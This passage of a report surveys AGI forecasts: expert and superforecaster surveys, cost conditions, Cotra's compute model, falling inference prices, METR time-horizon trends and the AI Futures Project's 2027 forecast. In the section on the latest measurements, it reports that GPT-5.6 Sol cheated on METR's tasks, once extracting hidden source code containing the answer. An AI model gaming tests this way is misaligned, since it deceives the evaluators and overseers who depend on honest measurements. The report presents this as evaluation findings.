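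Superforecasters also expected an earlier date than experts on a question based on an outside measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long the software tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate would take a human. The median superforecaster expected a system to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months more than experts had, which may be why they have since revised their views more than experts have.

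### Forecasts that start from a scenario

In the next two LEAP surveys, the organisers asked what would follow if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. The surveys did not produce a new date for AGI, but the answers are useful because they separate the speed of AI progress from its effects.

The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the slow-progress figure was 0.08%. Experts can evidently give answers well below 1% on a percentage scale when they think a risk is that small, so the public's 5% for extinction is a poor guide to how experts use the scale.

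In the same survey, the panel saw an even chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Because the AGI question requires a commercially available system, such a restriction could delay the panel's date for AGI without delaying when such systems become feasible.

The tenth survey, from June and July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects economic growth of 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, meaning that machines can match the best humans by 2030. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more in that case. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. So the experts expect faster growth, but do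 not think such machines would make the economy unrecognisable within twenty years.

A separate survey in 2026 also presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. Respondents first estimated how likely each scenario was, then predicted how each would affect growth, productivity, inequality and the share of people in the labour force. Only the likelihood estimates bear on whether powerful AI will be feasible.

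## How forecasts of cost and affordability are made

LEAP's definition of AGI includes a price limit, while Carlsmith's premise requires only that APS systems be "financially feasible". That phrase could mean that somebody can pay to develop such a system, that running it costs less than the human work it replaces, or that selling its services earns back the investment.

Whether someone can pay to develop an AI system, whether it is cheap to run and whether it makes a profit are separate questions. A government might develop a system for its intelligence service at a price no company could afford, and never sell it. A start-up's system might do legal research for a tenth of a lawyer's fee, and the start-up might still go bankrupt because its competitors charge less. For an argument about existential risk, the ability to pay for development matters most, since a single system with one rich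 owner could be dangerous. Running costs affect how many copies people use, and profits affect how long private investors keep paying.

### How strict the cost conditions are

The main forecasting questions set very different price limits. The table applies each limit to an hour of a software engineer's work, which costs $120, and an hour of a clerk's work, which costs $15.

| Milestone | Cost condition | Limit for the engineer's work | Limit for the clerk's work |
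|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems (Carlsmith) | None stated | None | None |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Cheaper than human workers | Under $120 | Under $15 |
| AGI (Good Judgment) | $25 an hour or less | $25 | $25 |
| AGI (LEAP) | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | $600 | $75 |

Good Judgment's cost limit is the strictest of these for the engineer's work, but it is looser than HLMI's for the clerk's. A machine that could do any job for $20 an hour would count as AGI for Good Judgment, but it would not count as HLMI while clerks cost $15 an hour. The definition of HLMI also doesn't specify whose wages count, so one respondent may have compared the machine with an American office worker and another with the cheapest worker anywhere who can do the task.

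The limits can also change over time. If competition from machines pushed the clerk's pay down to $5 an hour, a machine that costs $10 would no longer be cheaper. Inflation makes a fixed limit of $25 stricter unless forecasters adjust it. At 2% annual inflation, $25 in 2070 would buy about what $10 bought in 2023.

These differences change a forecast date more when costs fall slowly. If costs halve every year, a system that just meets LEAP's limit would take another two years and four months to become as cheap as a person. If costs barely fall, it may never become that cheap.

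### Cotra's model of who could pay for training

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, one of Carlsmith's sources for his 65%, is about the cost of development. It estimates when somebody could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Its basic structure compares two quantities for each year t:

required computation = R × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

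affordable computation = S(t) × C(t)

R is the number of operations that training would take with 2020 algorithms, and h is the number of years better algorithms take to halve that number. S(t) is the most, in dollars, that anyone would spend on one training run in year t, and C(t) is the number of operations a dollar buys that year. Training becomes affordable in the first year when the number of operations the largest budget can buy, S(t) × C(t), is at least the number training requires, R / 2^((t − 2020)/h).

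For example, suppose that in 2020 the largest budget is $100 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations, so a developer can afford 10²⁵ operations. If training requires 10³⁰, the developer is short by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. Suppose also that budgets double every two years, that the number of operations per dollar doubles every three, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every three. The gap then shrinks by 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.17 doublings a year, and closes after about 14 years, in 2034. The table shows how the date changes with other requirements and with slower growth in budgets.

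| Operations required with 2020 algorithms | Affordable if budgets double every two years | Affordable if budgets double every six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2032 |
| 10³⁰ | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10³⁴ | 2046 | 2056 |

Nobody knows how much computation is required, so Cotra used a probability distribution over possible amounts, based partly on her estimates for the human brain. The model's probability for a given year is the share of that distribution that developers could afford by then. If the three requirements in the table were equally likely and budgets doubled every two years, the probability would reach one third in 2029, two thirds in 2034 and 100% in 2046. Slower budget growth delays the smallest requirement by three years and the largest by ten.

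Cotra did not think that transformative AI would arrive as soon as someone could afford the computation, and Hadshar (2023) quotes her explanation in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because testing, regulation or a shortage of data could delay developers. She expected them to be too low for the distant future, because developers would probably have found a completely different route by then. She was willing to use the model as a rough forecast for dates ten to fifty years away.

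### What the 2022 tournament's forecasts did to the date

Participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk predicted several quantities that Cotra had estimated, including future spending on training, the price of computation and progress in algorithms. The Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers into her model but kept her distribution for the required computation.

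| Computation affordable by | Cotra's inputs (2020) | Superforecasters' inputs (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date from Cotra's estimate of about 2050 to about 2080. Both calculations used the same requirement, so the delay must come from slower growth in spending or computation per dollar, slower algorithmic progress, or some combination of these. In 2022, Cotra brought her own forecast forward to 2040.

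With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar reports that they gave a median of 3.8% when the institute asked them directly after the tournament, so the model's result does not show what they believed. The direct question defined transformative AI differently, as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, which explains some of the gap. But the model also assumes that enough computation leads to transformative AI, and a person can forecast computing prices without accepting that.

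Spending has grown very fast since the tournament ended. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Fourfold growth means doubling every six months, far faster than the quicker scenario in the example above.

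Company totals include the cost of serving customers, whereas the model's input is the budget for one training run. But if one run took 5% of Anthropic's current computing spending of about $40 billion a year, it would cost $2 billion, over four times what the company spent on all its computing in 2023. Any input based on slow growth in training budgets through the 2020s is therefore out of date. It is harder to say the same of the inputs for prices and algorithms, because most new evidence on them concerns the cost of running finished models, which can fall without training becoming cheaper.

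Updating the model's spending input to today's level would make its forecast date earlier, but spending can't keep growing this fast for long. A budget of $2 billion that grew fourfold a year would pass $2 trillion in five years. A forecaster who uses today's spending must therefore also estimate when growth will slow, and for dates after 2035 that estimate may matter more than the current figure.

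### Running cost per successful task

Cotra's equations do not include the cost of running a system after training. To compare that cost with a wage, we need the cost of a result that somebody can use, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking:

cost per usable result = (cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a task takes a person five hours at $60 an hour, or $300. An AI agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a person needs half an hour to check each attempt. A usable result then costs (10 + 30) ÷ 0.5, or $80. If checking takes two hours instead, the cost is (10 + 120) ÷ 0.5, or $260, which saves only $40. Even if the agent were free, the cost would still be $240.

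The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Retries often have a lower chance, because an agent that fails once may lack an ability that the task requires. If the agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, the company pays for one attempt and one check per task and gives the failed tasks to a person. With the half-hour check, the average cost per task is $10 + $30 + half of $300, or $190.

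*Work Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes an evaluation in which agents with comparable accuracy needed different amounts of human assessment to meet the same reliability standard. Another review, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), similarly warns that a cheaper configuration can raise a company's total costs if people have to redo more of the work.

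Recent tests show that the computing part of the cost is often tiny. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, and *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on 75 healthcare tasks. The last column below shows the cost of each attempt divided by the success rate.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Computing cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | $0.36 | $0.36 |
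| Office | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Healthcare | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | $1.82 | $3.58 |
| Healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | $4.72 | $8.23 |

Average costs understate the cost of the hardest successes. Opus 5.5 completed five more healthcare tasks than Sonnet 5.5 and cost $218 more in total, or about $44 per extra success. A company that needs nearly every task done will pay far more than the average for each of the last few.

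None of these figures includes the time people spend checking the work or the damage from mistakes. In the office test, Claude Fable 5 took a harmful wrong action, such as sending an email to the wrong person, in 1.9% of cases. If each such mistake costs $50 to fix, that adds 95 cents to the average task, almost three times the cost of running the model.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write tasks for training other AI models, and found that each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. These figures include the cost of rejected work. Price was a poor guide to quality, since two agents with nearly equal scores differed in cost by a factor of 2.3.

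Cheap attempts are less useful when the agent can't meet the standard of the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the Epoch staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the staff's marking scheme. When Epoch tested six models in November 2026, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee. A person therefore still has to find and fix the errors, and the savings depend on how long that takes.

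### How fast prices fall

Epoch has also measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Over three years, this cost fell 13-fold a year on average. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates this trend from 2023, and the summary adds that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

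At that rate, a system that costs five times as much as a person will match the person's cost after log 5 ÷ log 13 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A system that costs a thousand times as much will take 2.7 years. If the trend applies to APS systems, they will become affordable at most a few years after somebody first builds one.

The rate varies a lot, however. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In their best-known example, the cost of a 75% score on a science exam fell 725-fold in under 18 months. This is far from typical, since a 13-fold annual fall would give about 47-fold over 18 months.

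Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives roughly the same range. The Epoch AI piece uses the hypothetical example of an AI system that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. At those rates, the price would be $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two.

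Louis Yiven Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and used them to build an index of the price per token (a word or piece of a word) for models of equal capability. Almost all of the fall came from new models that could do more for about the same price, rather than from companies cutting the price of existing models. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

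| What the estimate follows | Fall per year | Time to close a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, when the score is new | 75-fold | 4.5 months |
| Cheapest way to reach a score, average | 13-fold | 7.5 months |
| Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold | 8 to 12 months |
| Cheapest way to reach a score, two years later | 4.7-fold | 12.5 months |
| Price per token at equal capability, across the market | 40% | 3 years and 2 months |

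Epoch and Zhu measured different things, which explains much of the difference. Epoch's figure tracks the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, including any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's tracks list prices across the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. Epoch's approach is better suited to estimating when a task becomes cheaper than human labour, because that requires only one sufficiently cheap model. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish any decline, but the token data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's result.

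### Does the trend apply to frontier agents?

The seven-and-a-half-month calculation starts from a task that some system can already do. It does not predict the cost of the first system able to do a harder task, and companies often reach new levels of performance by using more computation.

A task can cost more even when the price per token is lower. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's price per token is 20% lower than its predecessor's. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements showing that the model produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model on a set of nine tests, at an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. If a model's price per token is 20% lower but it uses four times as many tokens, each task costs 3.2 times as much.

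Once models have reached a given level of performance, the number of tokens needed to reach it can fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because each token from the newer model cost more. That is equivalent to a fall of about fivefold a year. So the cost of a particular ability can fall even while the best available system becomes more expensive.

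In a December 2025 note, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the first of these trends was making the best agents uneconomical. He used a METR chart showing how the length of software tasks that several agents could complete increased with the money spent on each attempt. Ord divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person needs for the same task, so his hourly cost is the price of replacing one hour of human work.

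At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of each agent's ability. Grok 4 rose to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, which it failed half the time. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. If so, each new time horizon would become affordable some time after an agent first reached it, and the delay would grow.

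Ord warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model and might be several times too high. His method also overstates the cost of an hour of work. METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of many lengths, so success on four-hour tasks can raise the estimate for an agent whose horizon is under two hours. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for the four-hour tasks by that shorter horizon.

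METR's records of individual runs suggest much lower costs than Ord's method does. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method gives a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Successful runs near the time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across successive leading models. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of human cost, the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, nearly as fast as with no limit.

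These lower figures are also biased, because agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Counting failed runs raises the median for some reasoning models but doesn't produce an upward trend. The records of individual runs are the better guide for a company deciding whether to use an agent on tasks the agent can usually complete. They give little reason to expect computing costs to delay the use of software agents by much. Neither calculation includes the cost of human checking or covers work outside software.

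### The $25-an-hour step in a forecast of under 1%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in 2023 that transformative AGI has a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They defined it as AI that can do almost all human work cheaply and that people can deploy on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each of several conditions, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied these probabilities together.

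| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power increases massively | 46% | 1.1% |
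| War, regulation, pandemics, depressions and other shocks do not derail progress | 38% | 0.4% |

The cost condition has the lowest probability of any single step, but the other steps together lower the total more. Someone who is certain that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour, and who accepts every other number, gets a total of 2.5% instead of 0.4%. Being certain about chips and power as well raises the total only to 5.4%.

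Whether 16% is reasonable depends mainly on how much computation an hour of human-level work requires. The hourly cost is the number of operations per second, times 3,600, divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. If human-level work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, it costs $3.60 an hour. If it takes 10¹⁸, it costs $3,600 an hour, and prices must fall 144-fold to reach $25. If it takes 10²⁰, prices must fall 14,400-fold to reach $25. Comparisons with the brain allow very different estimates of this computation, so a person's view of this step may depend more on a guess about neuroscience than on price trends.

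Evidence since 2023 favours a higher probability. Agents now do some software work that takes people hours at a computing cost far below $25 an hour, which shows that skilled intellectual work doesn't always need an enormous amount of computation. But there is still much human work these agents can't do, and the first system that can do almost all of it may be much larger or have to think for much longer. Prices are also falling. At a rate of 13-fold a year, a system that first costs $3,600 an hour would cost less than $25 in about two years, and at 4.7-fold a year in a little over three. Cost would be as great an obstacle as the 16% implies only if AGI arrived close to 2043, started out extremely expensive, or came after price falls had slowed sharply.

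The estimate for chips and power also looks low given what companies are building. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They base this on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and note that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware's use. If AGI needed far more computation than today's agents, the number would be much smaller, and the cost condition would probably fail as well.

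An early critic objected that low running costs and mass production of chips tend to occur together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already allowed for this, since their 46% forecast for chip production assumed that the earlier steps succeed and would otherwise have been much lower. Their multiplication is valid if they estimated the conditional probabilities well. Other critics doubted that they had fully imagined a world in which AGI already exists, costs $25 an hour and attracts correspondingly large investment.

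Another critic objected that the calculation includes shocks that could slow progress but none that could speed it up. Adding three accelerating shocks at 5% each raises the total to about 14%, and even at 1% each it is around 3%. The critic conceded that if AGI is decades away, an accelerating shock is less likely to close the gap than a slowing one is to widen it. Still, the original list leaves out events such as an investment boom, which has since happened.

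Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also disagreed with their critics about whether AGI at human prices would change much. They argued that millions of intelligent people are already available to hire for AI research, so research is limited by the willingness to spend money. A critic answered that a machine at the same hourly price could work around the clock, and that companies could copy it and dismiss it instantly. The disagreement affects how much cost matters to an economic transformation, but is less relevant to the feasibility premise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive "quite some time" before transformative AGI. Someone could therefore accept their 0.4% estimate and still think it likely that a few very expensive APS systems will exist by 2043.

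### What company finances reveal

Investors' willingness to pay is the most direct evidence on whether somebody can fund development. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Companies are building on this scale, so several of them could already afford an APS system that needed a few billion dollars of computation, though their spending doesn't show whether anyone knows how to build one.

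Sarma and colleagues go further and treat capital investment as a useful signal about AGI, because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong. Such investment is some evidence that informed people expect AI to become much more valuable. But investors can profit from better office software even if no one builds a system that plans and understands power, and they may also buy shares hoping to sell them before the boom ends. The amount invested doesn't show which of these outcomes investors expect.

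Revenue is better evidence that customers find present systems worth the price. In May 2026, Epoch AI put annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company on the *Forbes* list of the 2,000 largest public companies. Revenue per employee makes AI companies look more profitable than they are, because their main expense is computing, not staff. Anthropic's computing bill was nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

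A company's losses are also easy to misread, because they don't show whether its prices cover the cost of serving customers. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from customers, spends $6 billion running its models for them and spends $8 billion developing the next model. It loses $4 billion, although customers pay more than the service costs to run. A second company with the same loss might be charging half of what its service costs to run. If outside investment ended, the first company could keep its prices, but the second would have to raise them. Telling the two apart requires separate figures for serving customers and for development.

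The same distinction applies to the price trends. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the 13-fold fall came from investor subsidies. Subsidies can explain part of a fall, but they can't easily explain one that continues for years at that rate. If subsidies alone drove the trend, a company that began by charging the full cost of a service would be charging a thirteenth of that cost after one year and less than 1% after two.

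Falling prices can also hurt the companies that set them. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that public indexes of token prices fell sharply in the months before October 2026, raising doubts about the demand for computing power. If prices fell because computation became cheaper, both buyers and sellers may gain. But if companies had built more capacity than customers wanted, buyers still gain while investors may not get their money back.

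A crash would slow new construction and probably shrink training budgets, but it would not make existing systems more expensive to run. With the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre spread over five years, its owner needs about $8.5 billion a year to break even, before interest. If the owner went bankrupt and a buyer paid a quarter of the original price, the new owner would need only $2.8 billion a year to provide the same computation, a third as much.

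## Forecasts from capability trends and online crowds

Ord used METR's time horizons to estimate the hourly cost of an agent's work, but forecasters mostly use them to predict dates. The horizons of successive leading models form a nearly straight line when plotted on a scale where each step is a doubling, and forecasters can extend that line into the future.

### How METR measures a time horizon

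METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the analysts fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

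P(T) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time T, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of T at which that chance is one half. It measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The 80% time horizon is the point on the same curve where the chance of success is 80%, or H × 4^(−1/b). METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These figures imply a b of about 0.8. If b were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be a tenth of the 50% horizon.

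METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate. A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings, so models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 2.3 doubling times after they reach 50%. The length of that delay depends on which trend continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and extends each trend to tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours).

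| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2028 | October 2029 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates at 80% assume that the gap stays fivefold. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the gap was more than tenfold, which would push each date back by another doubling time.

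Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so fast growth over the first range is a poor guide to growth over the second.

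### The latest measurements

By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound equals the estimate for Opus 4.5. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long.

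A month later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

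Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

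The gap also appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that METR's trend implies with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of about 22 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, which would mean the delay is growing.

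### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
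- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

A company could reach the first milestone and still want to keep its human staff, because the milestone compares AI alone with people alone.

The group's model represents a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research by writing code and helping choose experiments, and faster research produces better AI systems. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so each forecaster states a range of plausible values for them. A computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and the results form a probability distribution over dates. The forecasters then adjust that distribution for what they think the model leaves out, and call the result their "all things considered" forecast.

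One of the most important judgements is how much less time each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring it to about six working years.

| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Time for ten doublings | Time until the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 months | Never |
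| 5% | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 40 months |

An infinite horizon makes some sense, since an AI system that could do everything people can do would not begin to fail at any task length. But the rows of the table fit past data almost equally well. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warned that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to this setting and that there is little data on it.

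The group first moved its dates later. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed a smaller speedup from partly automated research. By August 2026 the group had moved its dates earlier, and Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then reported on how much partly automated research speeds up progress, which the group had revised down in its December model.

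### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when they interviewed employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

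The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the report.) Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms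 contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the rate through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, she gets a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

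The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the rate scaling with the square root of labour. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take less than five times the labour, rather than nine times.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible.

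### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Attributing 80% of the measured increase to AI gives roughly this figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If AI caused only half of the increase, the figure would be 1.45. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

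All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no one deliberately and substantially slows development. They used several methods to estimate that date. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| **Simple extrapolations** | |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
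| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| **Filtered AI Futures model** | |
| Runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
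| Runs that also had an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

Filtering means keeping only the model's runs that match the new evidence. The February date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. In most of them, AI was already as good as a typical human researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026, and the feedback loop then produces the remaining progress. The simple extrapolations from Anthropic's data give later dates partly because none of them includes further acceleration from automation.

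A model that assigned the evidence a probability below 4% may be wrong, and filtering its runs cannot correct a structural mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors. Treating the February date as a refinement of the others would therefore be misleading.

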